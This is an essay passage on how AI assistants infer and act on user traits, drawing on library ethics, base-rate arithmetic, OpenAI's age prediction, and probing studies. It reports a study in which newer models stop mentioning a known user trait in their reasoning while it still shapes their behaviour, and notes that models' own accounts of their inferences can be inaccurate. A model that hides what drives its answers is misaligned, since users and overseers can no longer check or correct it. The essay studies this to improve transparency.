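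**Language.** The assistant hardly needs to guess which language to use, because it can see which one the user wrote in. If Maria writes in English, it should answer in English, whatever her name suggests. If her English is so unclear that the assistant can't tell what she wants, it can ask whether another language would be easier, just as it could ask someone called John. Offering Spanish specifically would mean acting on a guess based on her name.

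**Expertise** is the trait an assistant has the best reason to infer and act on. RUSA's list includes what a patron already knows, and the wording of a request is direct evidence of it. Someone who asks about the "target serum level" for lithium probably doesn't need to be told what lithium is. But patients with long-term illnesses pick up medical vocabulary, sometimes with large gaps in their knowledge. The assistant can skip the introduction and still mention that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, which a pharmacist can read in two seconds. It should judge expertise only from what the user has written about the subject. If two people ask the same question about a car engine, the assistant shouldn't explain spark plugs only to the one named Susan.

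**Gender in career advice.** The career advice a user needs depends on their skills, interests, and preferred pay and hours, all of which an assistant can ask about. GPT-5 asked for more context when users stated their gender, and should have done the same when its memory held only a sport. Many women would want to know about harassment or parental leave in a particular industry, and so would quite a few men. The assistant can mention parental leave to everyone who is comparing employers. If a user asks what it's like to be a woman on a building site, the assistant should discuss gender, because she has raised it and the answer depends on it.

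**Religion in meal planning.** Even when a user states their religion, the assistant can't be sure what they eat. Some Muslims drink wine, many Jews don't keep kosher, and many people avoid pork for non-religious reasons. Asking "Is there anything you don't eat?" covers all of them, as well as people with peanut allergies, and nobody has to explain why. For meal planning, designers who follow Conrardy and colleagues in adding a profile field for religion would do better to add one for diet instead. If a user says they keep halal, the assistant should apply it fully, including to gelatin in desserts and wine in sauces.

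Quietly leaving out pork for a user with a Muslim-sounding name would often be harmless, and the user would never notice. But the same guess might lead the assistant to leave wine out of a plan for guests or suggest a Ramadan timetable, and it wouldn't help an observant Muslim called Kevin. Asking about dietary restrictions works for both users.

**Politics in news summaries.** Tailoring a news summary to a user's inferred politics does as much damage when the guess is right as when it is wrong. If the assistant correctly guesses that a user is conservative and leaves out the parts of a story that conservatives tend to dislike, the user may enjoy the summary more but will know less about what happened. Article II of the Library Bill of Rights states that libraries should provide material presenting all points of view on current issues, which is hard to reconcile with giving each party a different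 version of the news. Someone who asks for the conservative case against a budget should get a well-argued one. The assistant doesn't need to know how they vote, because they have asked for the argument directly.

**Suspected pregnancy** is the hardest case, because it can matter enormously and people may have strong reasons to keep it private. Suppose a user mentions feeling sick in the mornings and asks whether to keep taking isotretinoin. Ignoring the possible pregnancy would be dangerous, but writing "Congratulations!" could devastate a user who has just miscarried, or reveal the guess to a partner reading over her shoulder.

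Drug companies avoid this problem by printing the warning in the leaflet for every reader. The assistant can do the same. Any answer about taking isotretinoin should include the sentence "If you are or could be pregnant, stop taking it and contact your doctor straight away," whatever the user's name is and whether or not they mentioned feeling sick. A man may not need the warning himself, but he may be asking for his girlfriend.

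If the user asks why she feels sick, the assistant should mention pregnancy among the ordinary explanations and suggest a test. That answers her question without assuming she is pregnant. The guess that she might be shouldn't change the next recipe she asks for or the advice she gets about a job offer.

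## When a guess would restrict access: harmful intent, distress and age

An assistant may withhold an answer because it suspects that a user wants to hurt somebody, is thinking of suicide, or is only fourteen. The four-question test for traits would prevent some mistakes, but a refusal needs a stricter standard. A condescending explanation of a lease is still usable, while a refusal leaves the user with nothing to work with and often no way to show that the guess was wrong.

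### Librarians asked for troubling information

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, a library school student, visited six public and seven academic libraries and asked for information on making a bomb. According to Rootes (2003), in *INFORMATION ETHICS, A PHILOSOPHICAL APPROACH*, Hauptman made sure each time that he was talking to the reference librarian, and he tried to seem like a person of questionable character. The librarians helped him anyway. Holt (2003), in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, a column for librarians in North Carolina, calls their assistance "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective)".

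Robert Dowd ran a similar test in 1989 with a question about illegal drugs. *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* (Ball and Oppenheim, 2005) reports that the librarians' responses varied, but none refused outright.

For *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide* (2001), Južnič, Urbanija and colleagues had researchers pose as patrons in Slovenian public libraries and ask for material on suicide and two other disturbing subjects. They assessed what the librarians said, how they behaved and the quality of the material they provided. The librarians weren't shocked and didn't seem to notice an ethical dilemma. The researchers concluded that the real issue was the quality of the service.

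None of these testers meant any harm. A librarian who judged Hauptman by his manner and turned him away would have turned away a student doing research. Hauptman doesn't seem to have sent a respectable-looking visitor with the same questions, so we can't tell from his test whether his manner affected how librarians responded. The poor help he sometimes got may not have been a disguised refusal, since librarians in other tests of the period answered only about half of ordinary factual questions correctly.

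Librarians' stated views are consistent with the tests. Ball and Oppenheim surveyed 100 librarians and 114 librarianship students in Britain in 2003. One item described a violent-looking person who asks for a book on fighting techniques and hints at using them on someone. Among the librarians, 76% disagreed that withholding the book would be permissible, and 12% favoured withholding it. The students were a little more cautious, at 66% and 20%.

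The example combines two different reasons for worry. One is that the person looks violent, which is true of many gentle people. The other is that the person said something hinting at using the techniques, and a librarian can ask what they meant. We can't tell from the survey which reason bothered the 12%.

### Professional or culpable

In *Professionalism or Culpability?*, Hauptman argued that librarians' responsibility for the community's safety outweighs their tradition of protecting anyone's right to seek information. He accused the librarians he had tested of following professional rules without making their own ethical judgment.

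Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, replied that personal ethics are a poor basis for refusing, since one librarian may object to bombs and another to birth control. He saw a conflict between two obligations that every librarian has, a special one to the patron and a general one to other people. Librarians should weigh how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, and how a refusal would affect everyone else who relies on the library. A librarian may refuse with "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that a patron means to injure someone, but not on a vague suspicion.

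It is easy to overlook how acting on a suspicion affects everyone else. In Bunge's example, a librarian reports students to their teachers for suspected plagiarism. Once other students hear about it, even the honest ones will avoid asking librarians for help.

Hauptman and Bunge disagree less than they seem to. Luo's *Ethical Issues in Reference* lists Hauptman's later criteria for ethical reference service, which start with serving all patrons equally and objectively but add that librarians shouldn't sacrifice everything for the sake of providing information. Bunge would accept both. They disagree about how sure a librarian has to be that a patron intends harm before refusing to help, and an odd manner and an alarming question are weak evidence of that intent.

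The public may side with Hauptman. The University of Illinois surveyed 1,181 people about library services. According to suicideinfo.ca's summary, only 10% of the public thought that books describing how to commit suicide should be available to anyone, compared with 66% of the librarians. So a company whose assistant follows librarians' norm of answering nearly everything can't assume that its users agree with that norm.

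Librarians still argue about neutrality. Jaeger and Jennings-Roche (2025), in *Clarifying Intellectual Freedom, Neutrality, and Professional Expertise to Better Defend Libraries*, complain that the profession never settled what neutrality means, and that many librarians have taken it to mean they should keep quiet, even about accuracy. But someone can be neutral about who is asking and still be frank about the material. In the British survey, 66% of the librarians favoured ordering a diet book that reviewers considered bad for readers' health. One respondent suggested also telling readers that experts had reservations, which would give every reader both the book and the warning.

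### Why intent is hard to infer

Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests, of which 100 come from people planning harm. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented and generous to the detector.

- true alarms: 90% × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 1% × 9,999,900 = about 100,000

Only about one flagged request in 1,100 is malicious. The general formula is:

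share of flags that are right = (m × c) / (m × c + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the share of malicious requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent requests that it flags. When m is tiny, f matters far more than c. To get even one true alarm for each false one, the developers would have to reduce f from 1% to 0.0009%, or about nine in a million innocent requests.

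Another problem for real detectors is that people with bad intentions can adapt. Someone planning an attack has good reason to claim to be a nurse or a novelist, and may well sound less alarming than an actual novelist who just types the question.

Holt describes a false alarm. Amy Simpson used a shared computer at her apartment complex in Raleigh to read a newspaper article headlined "Bomb School", about demolition training at a military base. Some days later the police came to see her, though she had only read a local paper that anyone could pick up.

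A detector's flags are more often right when it checks a narrower set of requests. Suppose 50 of the 100 malicious requests are among 10,000 requests for one dangerous procedure. If the same detector checks only those 10,000, it catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 100 others, so 31% of its flags are right. About two in three of the people it flags are still flagged wrongly, and it misses the malicious requests on other subjects. But the share of correct flags is several hundred times higher, with no more information about the people, because the request itself was much better evidence than anything about its sender. If the procedure is dangerous enough, the assistant can turn down all 10,000 requests without using the detector.

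### Limits on requests and limits on people

A limit on what an assistant will help with applies to everyone. If it won't give instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, a chemistry professor and a teenager get the same refusal. The assistant doesn't have to suspect anyone, and falsely claiming to be a professor doesn't get around the limit.

Such limits also deny help to innocent people, so they should cover only help that is too dangerous to give out even if nearly everyone who asks is harmless. Instructions for a mass-casualty weapon meet that standard, but instructions for picking a lock don't. Most people who ask about lockpicking have locked themselves out or taken it up as a hobby, and a burglar can break in without it.

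Assistants should still consider what users say about their purpose. An assistant should answer "How do I get into a locked phone?" but can decline "How do I get into my girlfriend's phone while she's asleep?" without guessing anything about the user. The user's words give it something close to Bunge's clear and certain knowledge. People also joke and write fiction, so an assistant that can't tell whether a threat is serious should ask.

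The case for librarians answering nearly every question rests partly on how little they do with the answer. John Swan, who debated Hauptman in print, argued that reading about building a bomb isn't the same as bombing. That is easier to defend when the librarian hands over a book and the reader has to do the rest. An assistant can do much of that work, such as simplifying a difficult passage, working out the quantities and explaining why the first attempt failed. Assistants also routinely interpret sources and advise people on what to do. Bunge thought librarians should do neither, because they aren't competent to, and should limit themselves to helping people find and use sources.

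Designers therefore can't copy all of librarians' permissiveness. But this is a reason for tighter limits on the help, not for judging the user. An assistant can explain to anyone in general terms how explosives work and why governments regulate them, and decline to troubleshoot anyone's attempt to make them. Someone who needs more for their job, such as a bomb disposal instructor, can get it through an employer or a scheme that checks credentials. A verified credential is a much better basis for giving that help than an assistant's impression of how professional a message sounds.

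### When someone seems to be in distress

In 1983 the magazine *American Libraries* asked its readers whether it was ethical to help a student find a suicide manual, "and is that all you do?" The second question is more useful for an assistant, because it can often answer and do something else as well. People discussing distress tend to consider only whether to answer or refuse.

Suppose a man writes, "My wife left in March and I don't see the point of anything now. How do I take her name off the lease?" The assistant should explain how to change the lease. It should also say something like, "You wrote that you don't see the point of anything. Are you having thoughts of suicide?" If he is in the United States, it should tell him that he can call or text 988 at any time. The reply quotes his words so that he can see where the concern came from, and it doesn't tell him that he is depressed.

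If the guess is wrong, he has read a few unnecessary sentences. If the assistant had given him only the phone number, he would have lost the help he asked for. Even if he were suicidal, he would have felt dismissed and would still have had the lease to deal with.

An assistant can add something to its answer on fairly weak evidence, but should need strong evidence to take something away. A hundred thousand false alarms are tolerable when each one only adds a kind sentence and a helpline number, but not when each one leads to a refusal, a locked account or a visit from the police. Someone who has said that they're safe still shouldn't get the number again after every message.

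Some requests are dangerous if the user is in distress, and for these, limiting the content for everyone works better than guessing who is distressed. An assistant shouldn't describe suicide methods to anyone, however cheerful they seem. A student writing an essay can still have the statistics, the history and the research on prevention. If a user says they want to die, the assistant doesn't have to guess, and it should talk about that before anything else.

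Telling a third party is a much bigger step. Most of the 212 reference librarians Luo surveyed said they turn to a supervisor or colleague when they face an ethical dilemma. A company whose assistant may alert a parent or the emergency services should likewise have a trained person review the conversation first, if there is time.

### What libraries allow children to read

ALA extended its idea of intellectual freedom to children and young adults only in 1972, as Jaeger and Jennings-Roche note, but it has held firmly to that position since. Article V and the privacy article of the Library Bill of Rights both protect minors. ALA holds that parents may decide what their own children read, but not what other people's children read, and that librarians shouldn't take the parents' place.

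Librarians don't all agree on when to restrict access. In Ball and Oppenheim's survey, 10% thought that a library shouldn't supply information on contraception or drugs to some patrons because of their age, and 48% favoured internet filters, contrary to their professional body's position. A protective instinct can also lead staff to restrict adults' access. One respondent said a manager had disciplined them for lending a book about the biology of skin to an adult with Down's syndrome, because he felt it was inappropriate for that person.

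In the United States, the law sometimes overrides ALA's position. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires libraries to install filters if they want certain federal funds and discounts for internet access. The filters must block obscene images on all computers, and images "harmful to minors" when minors are using them. ALA challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 2003, partly because adults can ask a librarian to turn the filter off.

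Idaho went further in 2024, passing a law under which a child or parent can sue a library that doesn't move material "harmful to minors" out of children's reach after a complaint. The public library in the town of Donnelly was too small for a separate adult section, so it announced that it would become adults-only. This threatened to keep children away from all of its books, though the law was meant to restrict only a few.

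Libraries seldom have to guess a patron's age to follow these laws. A child's library card is usually linked to a date of birth, and a librarian can tell a six-year-old from a forty-year-old by sight. An assistant often has only a typed conversation and a date of birth that the user may have invented. It also offers things that no library does, such as acting as a teenager's boyfriend for hours every night. An assistant therefore has more reason than a librarian to treat children differently, but is less able to tell which users are children.

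### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT's users in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the launch, and its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* gives the current rules.

- **Signals.** The system looks at how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, patterns of use, the general topics they discuss and the age they have given. It can override a stated date of birth.
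- **Default.** When the system isn't confident or lacks information, ChatGPT applies the more restrictive version.
- **Effect.** Users whom the system takes for minors get less graphic violence and no adverts, and ChatGPT limits sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also reduces content that promotes dangerous challenges or unhealthy dieting. They can still use it to learn and ask questions.
- **Notice.** If a new prediction moves an account out of the adult version, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account settings show which category the user is in.
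- **Appeal.** An adult can send a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes them within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

In August OpenAI turned the restrictive version into a product called ChatGPT for Teens. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the product also avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

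Age prediction is a form of profiling, and some of its signals are easy to misread. For example, a user who discusses school subjects may be an adult, such as a teacher planning lessons, a father helping with algebra or a student at evening classes.

OpenAI acknowledges that its predictions are imperfect. The help page has an entry for people who were switched from the adult version to the teen one, and another for people who had already given their date of birth. But neither document gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many adults or teenagers the system misclassifies.

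The right to appeal has also become less clear. In January OpenAI promised that users placed in the wrong version would "always" have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. The current rules guarantee this only to adults who lose the adult version because of a new prediction. Others have to check whether verification is available for their account.

### Published error rates

Some other ways of estimating age have high published error rates. Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested whether three language models that accept audio could tell the age of children under 13 from their speech. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their responses. Every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18.

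Some errors had nothing to do with how well the models processed children's voices. Software corrupted the recordings before they reached one model, which then estimated that young children were in their thirties and forties and made up explanations. A company replaced another model with a successor that refused nearly all questions about age. Stewart and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the whole chain of software, not just the model.

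Age is also hard to infer from text because a clue may be about somebody else, such as the user's daughter, or about the user's younger self. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for minors in Chinese conversations and has to make these distinctions. Talk of school or strong emotion isn't supposed to trigger a check. When the evidence is insufficient, the system doesn't label the user a minor, which is the opposite of OpenAI's default.

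Their method scored about 6 points out of 100 better than simply asking a similar model, on a measure that combines missed minors with false alarms. But language models or templates generated the test conversations, and half of the speakers were minors. Where minors are less common, the same error rates would mean that a larger share of the people flagged as minors are adults.

### A million accounts

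Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has a million accounts and 10% belong to minors. Its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

A third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults. The detector of harmful intent is wrong about a far larger share of the people it flags, mainly because people plotting violence are much rarer than minors. If only 3% of all accounts belonged to minors, nearly two thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

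The company can catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence. Suppose this raises the share of minors it catches to 95% and the share of adults it flags to 10%. It would then protect 5,000 more minors and restrict 45,000 more adults, or nine adults for each extra minor. Choosing the restrictive version when in doubt pushes the system toward flagging people on weaker evidence.

Restricting nine adults to protect one fourteen-year-old could be justified. Most of the adults would lose very little, and some wouldn't notice. Without the restriction, the fourteen-year-old might spend months in a sexual role play, or get encouragement to starve herself. If the restriction reliably prevented that, it would be hard to tell her parents that asking nine adults for selfies to check their age was too much.

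But the burden on adults isn't always small. A crime novelist may need violent scenes, and a survivor of abuse may want to write about what happened. Some adults have no valid ID, or have good reasons not to send a photo of their face to a company they've never heard of. OpenAI receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, which suggests that the selfie leads to a second guess, based on the user's face. Adults who look young may therefore still need an ID.

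The benefit to teenagers also depends on whether the protections work. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports tests that the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media ran before and after the launch of the teen version. One tester posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and discussed harming herself for 15 minutes, but the parent got no alert. Another tester, on a different account, wrote about needing a plan to end her life, and there was no alert after 30 minutes. Some of the other safeguards worked, but others failed, including the one meant to stop ChatGPT from doing children's homework.

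These few staged conversations can't show how often ChatGPT misses a real teenager in danger. But in the first test, the account was already linked to a parent and the tester described the danger openly, so a more accurate age predictor wouldn't have helped. Fowler thinks OpenAI should restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems. The age guess would then matter even more, because an adult mistaken for a minor would lose access to ChatGPT entirely.

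Some protections don't depend on the user's age. Adults get eating disorders too, and nobody benefits from an assistant that promotes unhealthy dieting. If the assistant avoids that with everyone, it protects the 10,000 minors the predictor missed and takes nothing of value from the 45,000 adults it flagged. Age would then matter mainly for content that is acceptable for adults but bad for children, such as sexual role play.

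Assistants may get better evidence of a user's age than a guess. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, provides for whoever sets up a phone or computer to enter the user's age, and for the device to pass apps an age bracket. Parents can enter a false age and children can borrow a phone, but the assistant would at least be relying on an age someone had stated, without having to study when users log in and what they talk about.

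### When a restrictive guess is acceptable

An assistant should restrict someone's access based on a guess only under these conditions. They are a proposal for designers, and no library body has issued them.

1. A limit that applied to everyone wouldn't work, or would take something valuable from most users.
2. The harm is serious, and tests show that the restriction reduces it.
3. The restriction covers only what causes the harm. A teenager who can't have a romantic role play can still ask how contraception works.
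4. The developer has measured how often the guess is wrong in both directions, among people like its actual users, and has published the results. These should include separate figures for groups that the system may misjudge more often, such as adults with learning disabilities.
5. The user knows about the restriction and can get it lifted quickly, with a choice of evidence.
6. The developer doesn't use the guess for anything else, and a guess alone never leads to a report to parents, employers or the police.

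Guesses about harmful intent fail nearly all of these tests. Limits on content already prevent most of the harm, and false alarms far outnumber correct guesses. People who are wrongly suspected also have almost no way to appeal, because no document proves that someone isn't planning to build a bomb, whereas an adult can prove their age with a passport.

A guess that someone is in distress doesn't justify withholding an ordinary answer. If a user asking about a lease seems distressed, the assistant can express concern and still explain the lease. But if a user explicitly says they are about to kill themselves or someone else, the sixth condition doesn't prevent a trained person from acting on that statement.

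Age is the one case of the three where a restrictive guess can be reasonable. OpenAI's system does well at notifying users, and it offers a real appeal to at least some of the adults it misjudges. Its restrictions are fairly narrow as described, provided ChatGPT still answers teenagers' questions about sex, drugs and their own health. But the system falls short on evidence, and OpenAI should publish how many adults it flags, how many minors it misses, how many appeals succeed and whether the teen version makes teenagers any safer. Parents need those figures as much as the misclassified adults do, because they can't tell from the settings page whether the system misses one minor in ten or one in three.

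## Showing, correcting and deleting what has been inferred

ChatGPT users can look in their account settings to see whether OpenAI has classed them as adults or teenagers. Most of an assistant's other guesses are harder to find. If an assistant concludes that a user is short of money and recommends only cheap hotels, the user sees a list of hotels with no sign that somebody else would have got a different one.

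Librarians have long had to deal with similar information, the record of what each patron reads, and they have mostly chosen to get rid of it.

### Why libraries delete borrowing records

In June 2004 an FBI agent came to the public library in Deming, Washington, and asked who had borrowed a biography of Osama bin Laden. A reader had found an alarming note in the margin and told the FBI. The library refused to say, and a grand jury then subpoenaed the name and address of everyone who had borrowed the book since November 2001. The trustees decided to fight the subpoena in court, and the FBI withdrew it. The note was close to a published quotation from bin Laden, so the writer may only have been copying it. Joan Airoldi, who directed the library system, described the case in *USA Today* in 2005.

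At most one of those borrowers had written the note. The rest would have come to the FBI's attention for reading a book about a man who was in the news every day. Patrons who know this can happen may decide not to borrow such books.

Library software commonly deletes the link between a patron and a book once the book is returned and any fines are paid, so that the library has no record of the loan to hand over. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the FBI wider powers to demand records in secret, which led some libraries to delete theirs more thoroughly. In 2003 the *New York Times* reported that librarians in Santa Cruz, California, were shredding their paperwork.

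Once a library deletes its borrowing records, someone who has read forty detective novels by the same author can't ask it which ones they were. Some libraries now offer a reading history that patrons can switch on, because patrons wanted one. The FBI could demand that history too, so the library should warn people before they switch it on.

### The library rules on data

ALA's privacy interpretation, last amended in June 2025, covers reference questions and interviews as well as loans. A library has to tell patrons what data it collects, who receives it and how long the library keeps it. Data collection that the service doesn't need should be off by default, and patrons who opt in can opt out at any time. The library should use the data only for the purposes it has disclosed, and keep it for the minimum time necessary.

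Libraries also shouldn't share personal data with vendors or other outsiders unless the patron explicitly agrees, or the law or an existing contract requires it. The contract exception is a weak point, since a library could sign a bad contract and then have to honour it. To address this, ALA wants libraries to negotiate better terms as contracts come up for renewal. The police get records only with a proper court order or other legal process.

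ALA's *Resolution on the Misuse of Behavioral Data Surveillance in Libraries* (2021) is stricter. Librarians drafted it in response to a speaker at a 2020 online security summit who had proposed installing spyware in university libraries to protect publishers' copyrights. It defines behavioral data surveillance as collecting identifiable data about someone's use of the library to monitor, track or profile them "beyond operational needs". ALA opposes the practice outright. It urges libraries and vendors never to exchange patrons' data for discounts, payments or incentives, and to apply the strictest privacy settings by default.

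The ALA wrote these rules for records, and an assistant can infer a lot from a very short record. If a user mentions rock climbing, the assistant might save "adventurous, probably single, good income". Those guesses may remain after the user deletes the conversation. An assistant that followed the library rules would have to treat each saved guess as a separate record, with a stated purpose and an expiry date.

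### Three ways to show a guess

An assistant can disclose a guess in the reply, in answer to a question, or in a standing panel.

- A stated assumption goes in the reply itself, such as "I've assumed you're travelling alone." It does the same job as a librarian restating the question, and the user sees it at the moment when a correction is most useful. There is room for only one or two per reply.
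- The user can ask, "What have you assumed about me?" This takes no extra space, but the user has to think of asking, and the assistant has to give a true answer.
- A panel lists the guesses in one place, where the user can change or delete them. It suits information that the assistant carries from one conversation to the next. Many people never open their settings, so a panel can't replace the stated assumption.

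The usual argument for a panel is that people have a right to know what a model has inferred about them. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that calls showing users these inferences an ethical need, partly because they may include legally protected traits. The practical argument is that the user is the only person in the conversation who knows whether an inference is right.

### TalkTuner, a panel for the activations

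In 2024 researchers at Harvard built TalkTuner, a panel beside the chat window that showed what a model was inferring about four of the user's traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each guess had a percentage that changed as the user typed. The percentages came from probes on Llama 2, a small open model from Meta that is now long out of date. If a guess was wrong, the user could click to change it, and the software would steer the model's activations toward the new value.

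Nineteen people tried the chatbot on everyday tasks such as planning a trip. They liked seeing the guesses, felt more in control, and noticed biased answers they might otherwise have missed. The study was small and can't show whether the guesses on the panel were the ones that shaped the answers.

A later paper, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), gives a reason to doubt the percentages. Garg argues that a probe's score means little until we know how well the same trait can be predicted from the text alone. If a conversation often mentions homework and mums, a program with access only to the text can predict that the user is a child. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the text largely explained some of their claims, while others held up. Without this comparison, a high probe score can't establish that the model has inferred the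 trait.

The controls are better evidence than the percentages, because steering shows whether a trait affects the answers. Garg presents the text comparison as a complement to such tests.

A panel for a current assistant would face two further problems. TalkTuner's probes were trained on artificial conversations, and Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial cues do badly on natural ones. Arora and colleagues also note that a model doesn't store its inferences at a fixed position in the text, which makes them hard to read off.

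The panel also needs a way to show that the model has no information about the user. In the three small models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the average representation of a user decoded as a European man with a middle income and no interest in politics. Confidence in most of those defaults was low. If a panel showed them to a woman in Lagos who had only typed "hello", she would reasonably conclude that the assistant had misjudged her. Showing "unknown" would be more accurate, because the assistant had inferred almost nothing about her.

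### Why asking the assistant isn't enough

Asking the assistant what it has inferred about a user would be much simpler than reading its activations. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, compares the two methods. Since a model may treat a woman as a man, the paper counts an answer as right if it matches the model's revealed belief, meaning the trait that the model's behaviour implies. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model sends them to an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that they live in Japan.

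They then trained a decoder, a second copy of the language model that takes in the first copy's activations and answers questions about them in plain English. The procedure had four steps:

1. They wrote descriptions of imaginary users covering 80 kinds of attribute, from gender to how often someone exercises, along with requests whose answers depend on the attribute.
2. They ran these through two Llama models and kept the cases where the reply fitted the description. This left about 79,000 examples for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger one.
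3. They trained the decoder on the activations from the user's request, with questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder didn't get the activations from the description, so it couldn't just copy the answer.
4. They tested it on attributes and kinds of conversation that it hadn't seen in training.

The hardest test used real conversations with people who had reported their gender. For the smaller model, the decoder identified the right gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. For the larger model, the decoder was right 47% of the time. When the researchers asked that model directly, its answers were right 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice.

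For the larger model, a score of 47% is no better than guessing between "male" and "female". Every prompt Choi and colleagues tried for revealing what this model had inferred was heavily biased, so they compared the decoder with people's real gender instead. The test therefore shows that asking the model was a poor way to learn the user's gender, but not how well the decoder read what the model had inferred. Asking did reasonably well in the artificial conversations, especially for traits other than gender. Choi and colleagues think gender is harder because models tend to avoid discussing it. They also suspect that asking will become less reliable as models get more capable, but two models from the same family are too few to establish a trend.

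In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told models that the user was a well-known AI researcher. Earlier models often mentioned this in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in under 3% of cases, though it still changed their behaviour. The trend isn't universal, since Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned it in 63% of cases.

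An assistant's account of itself is trustworthy where someone can check it. If it reports that its memory contains the words "vegetarian, lives in Leeds", the user can open the memory and look. But neither the user nor the assistant has a good way to verify a statement such as "I haven't made any assumptions about your background." The assistant could instead say something less reassuring but true, such as "I haven't saved anything about your background, but I can't be sure what else affects my answers."

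Corrections also need checking. Choi and colleagues tried two decoder designs that read traits about equally well. With one of them, they could adjust the activations until the decoder output a new gender or country, while the model's answers changed much less. If a panel used that design, it could show the user the corrected trait while the assistant went on recommending the same hotels.

Letting users type a correction may work better than giving them an elaborate control. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small test in which a three-billion-parameter model updated its representation of the user's age as soon as it was told that the user had changed. Designers should still check that the next answer changes.

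### What people make of guesses about themselves

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws conclusions about a person from their exported ChatGPT history. Eighteen regular users each rated about 12 conclusions about themselves, half that they had picked and half that the tool had marked as the most sensitive.

Most participants were curious rather than upset. Average comfort was 4 out of 5, and one participant compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising. Conclusions that were intrusive but expected averaged 3.2.

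Some of the discomfort came from errors. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had asked about something once and found it listed as a habit. But people also objected to some accurate conclusions. They rated 166 of the 215 conclusions as accurate, and for 23 of those they saw no good reason for the system to have the information. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to store anything about family or feelings.

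The participants wanted controls that an on-off switch for memory doesn't offer. They wanted to correct wrong guesses, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have guesses drawn from a single task expire when the task was over. They also wanted to see which messages a guess had come from, because this showed them whether the system had misread a joke or made something up.

The study's eighteen participants were at ease with AI and volunteered to have their chats analysed, so they were probably more relaxed about such analysis than most people. The conclusions also came from the researchers' tool and may differ from those ChatGPT draws. The study is more useful for learning what kinds of objection people raise than how common those objections are.

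### When to say nothing

Showing people what has been inferred about them can hurt them. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues unexpectedly found a remark about her perseverance under strain, drawn from a time when she was caring for someone while taking a heavy course load. It reminded her of that struggle. Seeing a guess about an illness could be much more harmful.

Suppose a retired man asks an assistant with memory about the same train three times in one week. The assistant might infer that he is developing dementia, but he may have lost his notes or be checking for delays. It should tell him when the train leaves and not say, "You may be experiencing memory loss," which could frighten him badly on evidence that no doctor would accept.

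The assistant can stay silent here because the guess has no effect. This suggests a rule for guesses that might distress someone, though no library body has issued it. The assistant may keep such a guess to itself if the guess doesn't change its answer and it neither saves nor shares anything about it. Otherwise, it has to tell the user or drop the guess. The worst case is acting on the guess without telling the user, for example by never mentioning dementia but leaving the complicated options out of the man's travel plans.

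Training the assistant not to mention its guesses isn't enough, and Holmov and colleagues point out that it may make those guesses harder to inspect. The developer has to check the travel plans.

The first of two exceptions to staying silent is urgent danger that the user could do something about. If someone asking for soup recipes mentions being terribly thirsty for weeks and losing a lot of weight, they may have untreated diabetes, which can kill. The assistant should give the recipes and add, "You mentioned constant thirst and losing weight. Please see a doctor today, because those can be signs of high blood sugar." Like the reply to the man asking about his lease, this repeats what the user said and doesn't give a diagnosis.

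The second exception is a direct question. If the man asks, "Do you think I'm losing my memory?", the assistant can tell him that he asked about the train three times, that people do this for many reasons, and that a doctor can test his memory if he is worried. This avoids lying to him with a flat denial or recklessly giving him a confident yes.

A panel raises the same problem. TalkTuner showed its guesses all the time, whether or not people wanted to see them. A panel that people have to open gives them a choice. It's better still if the assistant never saves guesses about health, sexuality or religion.

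### Memory in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, type corrections into it and delete items. When ChatGPT has used personal context in a reply, a "Sources" label may appear underneath, leading to the chat, file or email it came from. This is close to what participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study asked for, and improves on a panel hidden in the settings because users see the source next to the answer it affected.

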